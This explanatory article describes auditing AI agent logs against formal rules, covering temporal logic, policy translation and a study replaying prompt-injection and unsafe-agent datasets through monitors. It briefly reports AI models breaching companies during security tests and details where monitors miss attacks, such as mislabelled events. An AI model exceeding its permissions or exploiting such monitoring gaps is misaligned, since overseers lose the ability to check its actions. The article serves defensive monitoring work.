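# Auditing AI System Logs and Outputs Against Formal Specifications

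## What a conformance audit checks

A conformance audit compares the record of what a system did with a rule that states exactly what the system may do. Most of these systems are agents, which companies build by connecting a large language model (LLM), a program trained to produce text, to tools. Tools are functions that do things like look up an order, move money or send an email. Each time an agent runs, it leaves a record of its tool calls, their results and the messages it sent. The methods for checking that record come largely from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that tests single runs of a program against formal rules. Runtime verification predates LLM agents by about two decades, and most of its vocabulary applies to them.

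### Events, traces and specifications

An event is one recorded step, such as a tool call, a tool result or a message. A trace is the ordered list of events from one run of the system, and a log is the collection of traces under audit. Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers customers who want their money back. One trace might look like this:

1. the agent opens case 17
2. tool call: look up order 502
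3. tool result: delivered twelve days ago, price €80
4. tool call: ask the approval service about a refund for order 502
5. tool result: approved
6. tool call: pay the refund for order 502
7. tool result: paid
8. message telling the customer that the money is on its way
9. the agent closes case 17

The retailer has four rules for this agent.

- **Rule A:** no refund without an earlier approval for the same order.
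- **Rule B:** every opened case is eventually closed.
- **Rule C:** a refusal must give the customer the real reason.
- **Rule D:** tool calls and tool results strictly alternate.

These are ordinary business rules. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives examples of nearly the same form from customer service and finance: a business must hold the goods until payment is confirmed, and it must eventually pay every valid invoice, whether the next day or months later.

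A specification is a rule stated so exactly that every trace either satisfies it or does not, so the rule can be identified with the set of traces it allows. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) calls this set the *property* and the text that describes it the *specification*. Many texts can describe the same set. A rule written in English can also be ambiguous between several sets, which leaves it unclear which one the auditor checked. For example, Rule A, read literally, allows the agent to pay order 502 twice on a single approval, which the retailer may or may not have intended.

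Once the rule is a set of traces, auditing a trace means checking whether it belongs to that set. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, call this the mathematical essence of the field. In formal language theory, it is known as the word problem, which is to decide whether a given word belongs to a given language. Here the letters are events and the word is the trace.

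The choice of letters is part of the specification. An auditor of the refund agent has to decide whether "refund" means the tool call in step 6 or the confirmation in step 7, and which events to leave out. Rule D concerns only tool calls and results, so the auditor has to remove the messages before checking that calls and results alternate. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light whose green phase must be followed by red. If the recorder also logs a pedestrian pressing the button between the two phases, a rule about the *next* event fails even though the light behaved correctly.

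### Writing the set down

A set of allowed traces is usually infinite, so the auditor needs a finite description of it. Three formalisms do most of the work.

A **finite automaton** is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a trace once, from left to right, and accepts or rejects it. Three states are enough for Rule D: *ready*, *waiting* and *failed*. The machine starts in *ready*. A tool call moves it to *waiting*, and a result moves it back to *ready*. A result in *ready*, or a second call in *waiting*, moves it to *failed*, which it never leaves. The tool events in the trace above move it from *ready* to *waiting* and back three times, so it ends in *ready*.

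Even this small machine requires a decision about whether to accept a trace that stops in *waiting*, after a call with no result. On the literal wording it should, because calls and results still strictly alternate. A retailer that also wants every call answered would accept only traces that end in *ready*. The sets of traces that finite automata accept are called regular languages, and one can also write them as regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors. The stricter reading is (call result)\*, where the star means "repeated any number of times", and the literal reading adds an optional call at the end.

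Rule A needs an extra step because the approval and the refund must belong to the same order, and there is no limit on the number of orders. The usual method is to split the trace into slices, one for each order number, and run a small state machine on each slice. For order 502, the machine waits for either an approval or a refund. If the refund comes first, the trace violates the rule. If the approval comes first, nothing later in that slice can violate it.

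A **context-free grammar** is a set of rewriting rules that can describe nesting of unlimited depth, such as matched brackets. Suppose the refund agent may hand part of a job to a helper agent, which may hand part of *its* job to another, and every job that starts must end before the job around it ends. With the events *start* and *end*, two rewriting rules generate exactly the allowed traces:

S → (nothing)
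S → start S end S

Applying the longer rule twice and then erasing every remaining S gives "start start end end". No finite automaton can recognize balanced traces of every depth. If a machine with k states reads zero starts, one start, and so on up to k starts, two of these k + 1 inputs, say i starts and j starts, must leave it in the same state. If i ends follow, the machine must give the same answer in both cases, yet only the trace with i starts is balanced. The limitation disappears if the retailer caps the nesting at some fixed depth, because the machine can then keep one state for each level. Runtime verification uses grammars mainly for the calls and returns of computer programs, and Bartocci and colleagues remark that the field has explored such richer languages less, perhaps because few people need them.

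**Temporal logic** is a formal language for rules about order in time, and its standard form is linear temporal logic, or LTL. An LTL formula starts from basic statements that are true or false at each event, such as *refund* or *approval*, and joins them with "and", "or", "not", "implies" and a few operators for time. X p means that p holds at the next event. "p U q", read "p until q", means that q holds at some event from now on and that p holds at every event before it. From these come F p, "eventually p", which abbreviates "true U p", and G p, "always p", which abbreviates "not F not p". Rule B for case 17 then reads

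G (opened → F closed)

or in words: at every point, if the case has just been opened, there is a later point at which it is closed.

Rule A can be written as "((not refund) U approval) or G (not refund)", checked separately for each order. Logicians call this combination a weak until. The first part, "(not refund) U approval", is not enough on its own because the until operator requires approval to happen eventually. An order that was never approved or refunded would fail it, although Rule A allows such an order. The second part covers that case. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) uses a formula shaped like the first part for a real programming problem, in which no thread of a program may start before the program has finished setting itself up.

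Rule C looks simple in the same notation: G (refusal → real reason given). The timing is trivial, and all the difficulty is in deciding whether "real reason given" is true of a particular message. A labeller (a parser, a person or another language model) has to make that decision.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, because LTL's inventors had in mind programs that run forever. An auditor only ever has the beginning of such a trace, so Bauer and colleagues allowed three verdicts. A trace so far has *satisfied* the rule if every possible continuation satisfies it, and has *violated* the rule if no continuation does. Otherwise, the verdict is *not yet decided*.

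A checker needs a way to report "not yet decided", because with only two verdicts it would have to call "no refund ever happens" true until the first refund and then retract that. Leucker and Schallhart address this problem with two requirements. A checker must not announce a result that some continuation of the log could still overturn, and it must announce a result as soon as no continuation can. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) goes a little further and treats "not yet decided" as the absence of an answer, leaving true and false as the only truth values. It also notes that a compound rule can have a definite answer while none of its parts has one. For example, "The agent refunds this order at some point, or it never does" is true before anything has happened, though each half is undecided. An auditor who checks the parts of a rule separately and then combines the verdicts can therefore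 miss an answer that is already available.

The four rules behave quite differently under this scheme.

| Rule | Can an unfinished trace violate it? | Can an unfinished trace satisfy it for good? |
|---|---|---|
| A, for one order | yes, at a refund that comes before any approval | yes, at the approval |
| B | no | no |
| C | yes, at a refusal with a false reason | no, the next refusal may be dishonest |
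| D | yes, at two calls or two results in a row | no, the next event may break the pattern |

The verdict on Rule B is always "not yet decided". If a case is open, the agent may still close it later, and if every case is closed, the agent may open another and never close it. Bauer and colleagues call a trace *ugly* when no finite continuation of it can produce a definite verdict, and for Rule B every trace is ugly from the start. Such rules are common. They took 97 usable LTL formulas from a public collection of specifications that engineers had written for real software, and for 43 the checker could never reach a verdict (a later passage of the same paper gives 44). The collection predates LLM agents, so the share may well differ for company AI policies, but people often want rules of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow".

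An auditor can decide Rule B once the run is known to be over, because no continuations remain. LTL has a version for finite traces in which "always p" holds if nothing up to the last event broke it, and "eventually p" fails if p never came. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) adopts this version for agents' plans, because a plan is a finite list of actions. Under it, a finished trace with case 17 still open violates Rule B. The end of the trace also reveals the mistake in the first formula for Rule A. On unfinished traces, the strong and the weak until give identical verdicts at every step, so a test on live data would never distinguish them. They differ only when a trace ends with the order neither approved nor refunded. The verdicts on both rules can therefore depend on whether a trace is finished or merely stops where somebody exported the log.

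### Audit, monitoring and proof

The same specification can be used to monitor an agent as it runs or to audit it afterwards. A monitor gives a verdict after each event, so it can raise an alarm at an unapproved refund in time for somebody to act. An audit works from the stored log, by which time the refund has already been paid. However, the auditor usually has complete traces, can read them backwards as well as forwards, and need not worry about slowing the agent down.

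Monitoring and auditing involve similar computations. Alamdari and colleagues define a monitor as a program that assigns a verdict to the trace so far, and a log auditor as a program that returns a list of verdicts, one for the trace as it stood after each event. Replaying the log and calling the monitor after every event therefore turns any monitor into an auditor. The first "violated" in the list marks the event at which the violation became certain, which is the event a human reviewer will want to see. The larger difference is institutional, because an audit is a systematic examination of past behaviour that an outside party can carry out.

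Neither of them proves anything about the agent itself. A proof that the agent *cannot* issue an unapproved refund would have to cover every run it could produce. Model checking, the standard automatic method for this, takes a mathematical description of the system and checks whether all its possible traces are allowed. This is harder than checking one trace, and it requires a description that is both accurate and small enough to analyse. There is normally no such description for a system driven by an LLM, which responds to whatever customers type. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for LLM agents, from a systematic search that ended in May 2026, and concluded that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plans at the level of whole tasks.

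An audit can check a black-box system without a description of it, as long as the system leaves a record of its runs. The findings apply only to those recorded runs. If an audit finds no unapproved refunds in ten thousand traces, that is evidence about the next trace only if the next trace resembles them.

### Why auditors inspect only a part

In principle, an auditor could run every check on every event of every trace. This is often realistic for Rule D, because a three-state machine needs almost no computation per event. In other cases it is infeasible, for largely unrelated reasons.

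An auditor may have **too many traces** to read. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a review of 141,006 past cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that the company found three incidents spread over six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had roughly a 96% chance of seeing none of the six. Auditors therefore need to choose traces well and work out what those traces allow them to conclude about the rest.

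A single trace may be **too long**. An agent that works for days can produce more events than a person can read. Giving the whole trace to a language model is not a safe alternative, because Alamdari and colleagues found in controlled experiments that LLMs reasoned much less accurately about order in time as the relevant events moved further apart. Length alone is seldom a problem for a simple automaton if the events are already machine-readable, but it becomes one when fetching or interpreting each event takes time or money. Choosing which traces to check does not help, since even one is too long to check in full. The auditor has to read selected stretches within the trace, using a method that reliably catches traces that are far from conforming, though it may miss one with a single fault.

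The **meaning of an event can also take a lot of work to judge**. A parser can easily recognise a refund call. To decide whether a refusal gave the real reason, somebody has to read the message, find out from earlier events why the agent refused, and compare the two. Even a modest log can require more of this work than a review team can handle. Auditors can reduce the work by using the parts of the rule that are easy to check to find the events that need judgement. Rule C can fail only at a refusal, so a trace with no refusals needs no reading, and a trace of 400 events with two refusals needs two judgements. If even that is too much, a cheaper labeller can replace the expert, provided somebody measures how often it errs. Adding more traces will not correct a labeller that consistently makes the same mistake, such as accepting every politely worded refusal as honest.

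## Turning a written policy into a formal rule

The retailer's four rules were short and already fairly exact. In a real policy, a rule like "get confirmation before refunding" is more often one sentence among several pages of guidance for staff. Somebody has to decide what that sentence means and choose a formal language for it before a program can check traces against it. A mistake at this stage is worse than a mistake about a single event, because the checker will silently repeat it on every trace.

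### What each formalism can state

The choice depends on what the rule constrains. Some rules concern only the order of events. Others also concern the data in those events, the time between them, or how often something happens.

| Formalism | A rule it can state | A rule it cannot state |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | tool calls and results alternate | every helper's job ends inside the job that started it, at any depth |
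| Context-free grammar | the rule about helpers' jobs | the refund and the confirmation concern the same order, with no limit on the number of orders |
| LTL on finite traces | a refund comes only after some confirmation | every second event is a status update, and others may be too |
| First-order temporal logic | a refund comes only after a confirmation for the same order | the confirmation came at most 24 hours earlier |
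| Metric temporal logic | a refund comes within 24 hours of some confirmation | the confirmation was for the same order |

LTL on finite traces and finite automata are nearly interchangeable. Every such formula has an equivalent automaton, and checkers often run the automaton. The only automata without an equivalent formula are those for rules that count in cycles, like the one about status updates. A two-state automaton can keep track of odd and even events, but no LTL formula can. Few business policies need this, so an auditor loses little by writing in LTL, which a reviewer can usually read more easily than a table of states.

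First-order temporal logic adds variables, so a rule can begin "for every order o". Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators. Many policies need both, and metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) combines them. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, use it for parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Their rule for the right to erasure is

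for every person s: G (erasure(s) → G not mentions(s))

After a person's data has been erased, no event may disclose that person's identifier. To check this rule on a growing trace, the violation can be written as a formula that refers only to current and past events, "mentions(s) and once erasure(s)", where "once p" means that p holds now or held at some earlier event. A checker for this rule needs more memory than one for a 24-hour rule, because it has to remember every erased person for as long as it runs, while the other can forget anything older than a day.

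Sums and limits are usually handled outside the logic. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of an agent that needs approval before a refund and may refund at most $42. Their system, ContrAgent, does the arithmetic in ordinary code at each event and passes only a true-or-false result to the automaton. It keeps running totals in counters outside the automaton, so the automaton stays finite.

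A limit on the violation rate is best handled the same way, with a formula that checks each refund and an ordinary program that computes the rate. Suppose the retailer tolerates unconfirmed refunds as long as they make up at most 2% of all refunds in the past 30 days. Plain LTL cannot express this rule, even with backward-looking operators such as "once". LTL has no clock, and the rule compares two counts that have no upper limit, which no machine with a fixed number of states can do. If the window were the last 1,000 refunds instead of 30 days, a formula would exist in principle. But a checker would have to store which of those refunds were violations, and there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to place 20 violations among 1,000 refunds.

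### One sentence, several formulas

To translate "get confirmation before refunding" into a formal rule, the auditor first has to decide which events the words refer to. The auditor might define "refunding" as the call to the refund tool and "confirmation" as the customer's agreement to the refund. But a customer might write "I already confirmed this yesterday" when the log contains no earlier confirmation. Kahani and colleagues faced the same problem with consent to marketing emails. They decided that only the application's own consent mechanism can create a consent event, so a customer's claim in the chat does not count as one.

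The next word, "before", more plausibly means "at some earlier event" than "immediately before", since a retailer would hardly object if the agent looked up the price in between. The word also leaves open whether a confirmation must happen even when no refund does, which is the difference between the strong and the weak until in Rule A. The example by Xiao and colleagues requires an approval to occur, which suits a task meant to issue a refund but not every customer session.

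That leaves the question of which confirmation counts. The sentence does not settle it, and at least four answers are reasonable. Consider this trace:

1. Monday 09:00: the customer confirms the refund for order 502
2. Monday 09:10: the agent refunds order 503
3. Monday 09:20: the customer confirms the refund for order 504
4. Monday 09:30: the customer withdraws the confirmation for order 504
5. Monday 09:40: the agent refunds order 504
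6. Wednesday 09:00: the agent refunds order 502

In the formulas below, "p since q" means that q held at some event up to now and p has held at every event after it, including the present one. All formulas except the top one apply to every order o.

| Which confirmation counts | Formula | Refund of 503 | Refund of 504 | Refund of 502 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any earlier one | G (refund → once confirm) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
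| one for this order | G (refund(o) → once confirm(o)) | violation | allowed | allowed |
| one for this order, at most 24 hours old | G (refund(o) → once[≤ 24h] confirm(o)) | violation | allowed | violation |
| one for this order, not withdrawn | G (refund(o) → (not withdraw(o)) since confirm(o)) | violation | violation | allowed |

The trace as a whole conforms if any earlier confirmation is enough, and violates the rule otherwise. Like Rule A, all four formulas let the agent refund an order twice on one confirmation, and forbidding that would take another formula. The auditor can't determine by logic alone which formula the retailer wants, so somebody with authority over the policy has to decide. It is probably easier to show that person Wednesday's refund and ask whether it was acceptable than to show them a formula.

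The same gap appears in published rules. In the GDPR study, any earlier consent for the same purpose satisfies the consent rule as printed, even if it came from someone other than the person whose data the agent is using. This omission is harmless in a session with one customer. The rule also does not check whether consent was withdrawn, although the GDPR lets people withdraw it at any time.

### How accurately programs translate policies

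Writing such formulas takes training, so several groups have built programs that translate English into temporal logic. Their published accuracy ranges from near-perfect to poor, mostly because the figures measure different parts of the job. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates these parts with a benchmark called VLTL-Bench. A translator first replaces each phrase that names an event with a placeholder, then turns the resulting sentence into a formula, and finally connects each placeholder to a name that the system uses, a step called grounding. In one of the benchmark's sentences, a warehouse robot must always be delivering a "long chair" to the loading dock, waiting, or looking for a "glass for alcoholic beverage". Grounding this sentence requires matching the long chair to *bench* and the glass to *wine_glass*.

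Three existing translators were tested on three sets of sentences, one each about a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. The ranges cover all three sets.

| Translator | Correct formulas, with placeholders already in the sentence | Correct formulas for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| NL2TL | 100% | 46–60% |
| nl2spec | 88–92% | 30–35% |
| NL2LTL | 37–42% | 26–38% |

The middle column resembles the accuracy reported in earlier papers. An auditor needs the right-hand column, because a formula about "prop_1" cannot be checked against a log. Grounding accounts for most of the loss. In the warehouse, the best language model tested connected only 34% of the placeholders to the right name. The figures are somewhat unfair to nl2spec, which normally lets a person correct the translation, because the benchmark left that feature out.

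Much of the same team later built *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) to fix the grounding step. It first selects the action (such as *deliver*), then selects from only the objects that action can take. Its translations were entirely correct 93% to 98% of the time, compared with 39% to 74% for the best earlier system that did its own grounding.

That is a large improvement, but on a narrow test whose sentences come from 43 templates and whose settings each have at most seven actions and 175 objects or places. When English and colleagues held one setting out of the training data, GinSign's F1 score for choosing that setting's objects, which penalizes both missed and mistaken matches, was only 61% to 73%. GinSign also handles only plain LTL, with no variables or time limits. It could therefore produce the formula for "any earlier confirmation", but not the general rule for "one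 for this order" or the 24-hour version, which are the readings a retailer is most likely to want.

Other evidence supports this, though it is limited. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations kept their meaning. That benchmark tested translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, so the figure does not carry over to temporal logic. They also give the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of their nine main claims. The language models in the VLTL-Bench experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably have less trouble recognising a bench, but they still could not find a decision in a sentence if the writer never made it.

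### From a privacy policy to a set of automata

Privacy policies are a more promising target because they tend to follow a common structure. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) uses this structure to translate a whole policy at once. The tool reduces the policy to a list of entries, each giving a type of data, how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, who else receives it, and how long the company keeps it. Four language models (Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek) read the policy separately, and the tool keeps an entry if enough of them extract it from the same passage.

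Zheng and colleagues calculate how much confidence such a vote deserves. If each of M models judges an entry correctly with probability α, and m of them vote for it, the probability that the entry belongs in the policy is

1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2m − M))

If four models are each right 80% of the time and three of them vote for an entry, the formula gives a 94% probability that the entry belongs in the policy. It assumes that the entry had a 50% chance of belonging before the vote and that the models err independently. The paper describes independence as an idealisation, since models may share training data. If all four had learned the same misreading of a legal phrase, they would all vote for it, and the formula would treat the misreading as nearly certain to be correct. Claude extracted 20 types of data from Google's Gemini policy, but only 12 were supported by at least three models. Even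 unanimous support would not show that a lawyer would agree with the models.

The tool then builds small automata for each type of data. Suppose a policy allows an agent to collect email addresses directly from users, use them for its task, pass them to Google Workspace, and keep them for 30 days. The automaton moves to *collected* when a user types in an address, and a timer starts. It moves to *processed* when the agent uses the address for the task, and to *disclosed* when the agent sends it to Google Workspace. If the agent sends the address to another service, or uses it after day 30 without collecting it again, the automaton has no available move, so the tool reports a violation. The tool also reports any sensitive data that has no automaton.

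Zheng and colleagues claim that this check is exact, meaning that the automata accept a use of data if and only if the policy permits it. Here "the policy" means the list of five-part entries, not the document, so if the models dropped a clause, the automata will enforce a policy without it. The guarantee also assumes that the tool has labelled the data in the trace correctly.

Some of the simplifications are severe. The tool records the purpose of using data only as "relevant" or "irrelevant", and data counts as relevant if it appears again later in the task. A promise to use location data "for security reasons" therefore becomes permission to use it for anything the task involves. The tool measures how long a company keeps data by when the data last reappears in the agent's activity, so it would not detect a company that stored an address for years without using it. Some clauses cannot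 be expressed as formal rules at all. For example, OpenAI says in its policy that it considers "a number of factors" in deciding how long to keep data, which Zheng and colleagues found too vague to translate.

### Comparing a formal rule with the legal text

Auditors can look for such losses by asking a reader who has seen only the original text. Kahani and colleagues did this for four GDPR principles. They ran customer-service, airline, medical and banking agents through conversations designed to provoke violations. A fixed program, separate from their monitor, checked each trace against the company's policy file for violations. They then gave a language model the transcripts and the relevant GDPR articles, but not the formal rules.

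The model agreed with the program on 88% of the 251 violations that the program had found. Agreement was 100% for erasure, 99% for data minimisation (using no more data than the purpose needs), 91% for purpose limitation (using data only for purposes the company has declared) and 71% for consent. The model also reported violations in 4% of the harmless conversations.

The differences depend on how much interpretation each rule needs. For erasure, a reader only has to find a deletion request and a later mention of the same person. Consent is harder because the GDPR does not always require it. A company may process some data on the ground of "legitimate interest", and the formal rule uses the policy file's list of purposes the company has put in that category. A reader with only the legal text has to work out which purposes qualify. Kahani and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real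 ambiguity about when a message sent through a support channel needs consent.

That explanation is plausible, but a single judge cannot confirm it. The judge was gpt-4o-mini, the same small model that powered the agents, and it may just be bad at questions about consent. Several data protection lawyers could settle the matter by reading the disputed cases. If they disagreed with each other, the law would be ambiguous. If they all agreed with the formal check, the judge would be wrong, and if they all agreed with the judge, the formal rule would need rewriting.

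The formal check had already flagged all 251 cases, so the agreement rate cannot reveal violations that the formal rule misses. The perfect score on erasure also does not show that the rule matches the law, because two readers who both forget the law's exceptions will still agree completely. The basic rule omits the exceptions in Article 17, such as when a company has a legal duty to keep records.

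### Words that resist a definition

A better definition might help in the consent example, but some words remain hard to apply however carefully we define them. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave one reason in his 1945 paper "Verifiability", where he argued that most words for things in the world have an *open texture*, meaning that we can settle every doubtful case we know of but cannot foresee every case that may arise. He imagined an animal that looks and acts like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size. Our definition of "cat" doesn't settle whether this animal is one, because nobody thought it needed to. Open texture therefore differs from ordinary vagueness, which we can fix by adding rules.

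H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy, most fully in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought this was unavoidable because lawmakers cannot anticipate every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in an unexpected case before it comes up.

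A formal rule can also fail to cover new cases, and the gap is harder to notice than in a written policy. Suppose a retailer's policy tells its AI agent to "get confirmation before refunding", and the formal rule defines a refund as a call to the refund tool. A year later, the retailer gives the agent a second tool that issues vouchers, and the agent sends a customer an €80 voucher without confirmation. A person reading the policy would wonder whether a voucher is a refund, but the checker reports that the trace conforms because the agent never called the refund tool.

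Discretion causes a different difficulty. A policy might allow a goodwill payment "where appropriate" because its author wants the person handling the case to weigh circumstances that no list would cover. An auditor can replace the phrase with "up to €20 if the parcel is more than a week late", but that is a new policy, and the retailer may not want it. A requirement to reply "warmly" is also hard to define, because warmth is a matter of degree and depends on how the customer takes the message. A rule could require the customer's name and a word of thanks, but an agent could follow it and still write a cold message.

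The usual reply is that a rule can be partly formal. Like Rule C, it can have a formal frame containing one or two predicates that somebody has to judge, so the rule about warmth becomes G (closing message → warm). This keeps the number of judgements small and lets two auditors who disagree about a trace find the exact message they disagree about.

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found no formal specification of how to put a claim into checkable form. But fact-checkers do have a code of principles, and four of its five commitments concern procedure, such as being open about sources and methods. An auditor could check much of that without deciding whether any particular claim is true.

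Splitting the rule helps less when most of it depends on the judged part. The formal frame in "G (the agent acts appropriately)", for example, contributes nothing. Exceptions can have a similar effect. If the retailer requires confirmation "unless the circumstances are exceptional", someone has to judge the circumstances every time a confirmation is missing. The method works best for narrow questions about a single event, such as whether a particular refusal gave the real reason.

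An auditor can also leave out the parts of a policy that need judgement, as long as the report makes that clear. For one set of customer-service benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues kept only the 37 policy rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, so an agent that obeys all 37 may still have broken the policy.

### Testing the rule itself

A formula is a small program and can have bugs, so it needs tests before an auditor relies on it. ContrAgent translates each formula back into English for a person to review. The review catches crude errors, but a reviewer may well read "after a confirmation" and assume it means a confirmation for the same order, even if the formula accepts one for any order.

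Example traces are more reliable, and the auditor needs both traces that should pass and traces that should fail. VLTL-Bench supplies one of each for every sentence. With the best translator, 71% to 80% of formulas gave the correct verdict on the conforming trace and 75% to 81% on the violating trace, but only 46% to 61% were right on both. Almost exactly the same share of formulas were correct, so hardly any wrong formula passed both tests. Real policies are messier than these template sentences and will need more than two traces each.

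The auditor can produce many of the failing traces by altering a good one. Suppose the good trace shows the customer confirming the refund of order 502 and the agent paying it ten minutes later. If the auditor deletes the confirmation or moves it after the refund, the trace should violate all four formulas from the table. The formulas give different verdicts if the auditor instead changes the order number in the confirmation, delays the refund by two days, or inserts a withdrawal between the confirmation and the refund. All four formulas allow the refund to be repeated straight away, so testing a repeat doesn't distinguish them, but it lets the auditor ask whether the policy should allow it too. Each altered copy tests one decision about what the policy means, and the policy's owner can check the verdict without reading any logic. It also helps to alter the formula. If the auditor removes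 the 24-hour limit and every test still gives the same verdict, none of the tests was checking that limit.

A second implementation of a rule can reveal programming errors. Kahani and colleagues wrote their GDPR rules in three languages and compared the verdicts. The Python version matched the MFOTL version on all 400 traces and matched a version in Rego, a language for access policies, on all 720. This is good evidence that the three programs implement the same rule, but it is no evidence that the rule expresses the GDPR correctly.

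Finally, the auditor has to check whether traces satisfy the rule only because its condition never arises, which logicians call *vacuous* satisfaction. "Every refund follows a confirmation" is true of any trace without refunds, so a log of 10,000 conforming traces might contain only 12 that tested the rule. The auditor should count how often the condition occurred and report that number next to the verdict.

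In the GDPR study, the monitor raised no false alarms on harmless conversations, but it could not have raised any under the erasure rule, because nobody in those conversations had asked for erasure. A useful test would be a conversation in which the agent properly deletes a customer's data and then writes "we have deleted the records for alice@example.com". On a literal reading, that message violates the formula.

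Vacuity can also hide a conflict between rules. ContrAgent looks for conflicts by testing whether all the rules can hold together. Suppose one rule requires the customer's confirmation before any refund, and another forbids the agent to contact the customer until the refund has gone through. If the agent can only get confirmation by contacting the customer, it can never issue a refund without breaking a rule. A trace with no refunds satisfies both rules, so a simple test would find no conflict. The auditor has to check whether some trace satisfies every rule and contains a refund.

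## Recording a log that can settle the rule

Rule A forbids a refund without an earlier approval for the same order. To check it, a program needs records of both refunds and approvals. If the retailer's software logs refunds but not approvals, the program will report every refund as a violation, including those that a manager approved by phone. Even if the formula is correct, the auditor can't tell from these reports which refunds broke the rule.

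### Replaying other people's logs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran into this problem when they applied formal rules to logs that other researchers had already published. They used three collections that researchers built to study attacks and unsafe behaviour:

- **AgentDojo** contains runs of agents doing banking, travel, office and workplace-chat tasks. In some runs, an outsider has planted instructions in text that the agent reads. The main analysis covers 6,680 attacked runs and 123 harmless ones, all by the model GPT-4o.
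- **STAC** contains 483 chains of tool calls that look innocent one at a time but together do harm.
- **R-Judge** contains 571 agent records, of which 301 are labelled unsafe and 270 safe.

The team used stored runs and ran no agents itself. A script turned each run into a stream of typed events by looking for ordinary verbs in tool names. A tool with "delete" in its name produced a *destructive* event, and one with "confirm" produced an *approval*. The script recognised five types of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending information out, and operating a device or changing a setting. Each type had one rule, which required an approval earlier in the stream. MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, then checked the streams against these rules.

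For example, in one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deletes the entry. The script drops the search and the read, and records the other two calls as an approval and a destructive action. MonPoly reports no violation because the approval comes first. In another chain, the agent sends data out without any approval, and MonPoly reports a violation.

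| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | the collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Temporal logic contributed little to the AgentDojo results, though they resemble those of a moderately good detector. AgentDojo records no approvals, so no risky action could satisfy its rule, and MonPoly flagged them all. Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of forbidden verbs would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also flagged about four in five harmless runs, because paying bills is a normal part of those tasks.

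Most of the unsafe records in R-Judge are unsafe because of what the agent wrote, such as private information or bad advice, and no pattern of tool calls reveals that. The same is true of roughly 29% of the STAC cases. Logging approvals better would not help with these cases, because somebody has to judge the text, as with Rule C.

The monitoring software seems to have worked. Three other checkers, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly. But all four read the same event stream, so their agreement doesn't show whether the script assigned the correct type to each event.

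The script made mistakes. The team compared its types with hand labels for 54 tool names. When the script assigned a risky type, it was right 90% of the time (precision), and it found 84% of the types in the human labels (recall). An earlier version had a worse bug. It treated the letters "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, even when they appeared in "Slack", the name of a workplace chat program. Whenever an agent invited somebody to Slack, the script recorded an approval, which suppressed every later rule in that run. Fixing this raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

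Under three other reasonable ways of assigning types to the tools, overall detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. The headline figures therefore depend noticeably on how someone sorted the tool names into types.

### Using the history that the log does contain

AgentDojo has no approvals, but its banking runs record whom the customer has paid before. In two hypothetical runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, it pays a supplier who appears among the past transactions, while in the attacked run it pays an account that appears only in the text of an email. Both runs make the same three types of call, so an auditor needs the data from the first two calls to tell which run was attacked.

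Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the approval rule for money with a rule about payees:

for every payee p: G (transfer(p) → once known(p))

"Known" means that p has appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. The payee rule cut the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but it also cut detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails, which accepted only recipients from the user's own contacts, reduced false alarms in the office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

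The GPT-4o data include only 25 harmless banking runs, so the drop from 44% to 24% is a drop from 11 runs to 6. The team also pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models and found that the payee rule removed the alarm in 75. It could not have added any alarms, because it can only flag runs that the approval rule already flags. The pooled data show that the reduction is not limited to GPT-4o. The payee rule will still stop an honest first payment to a new supplier and miss a fraudulent payment to an old one.

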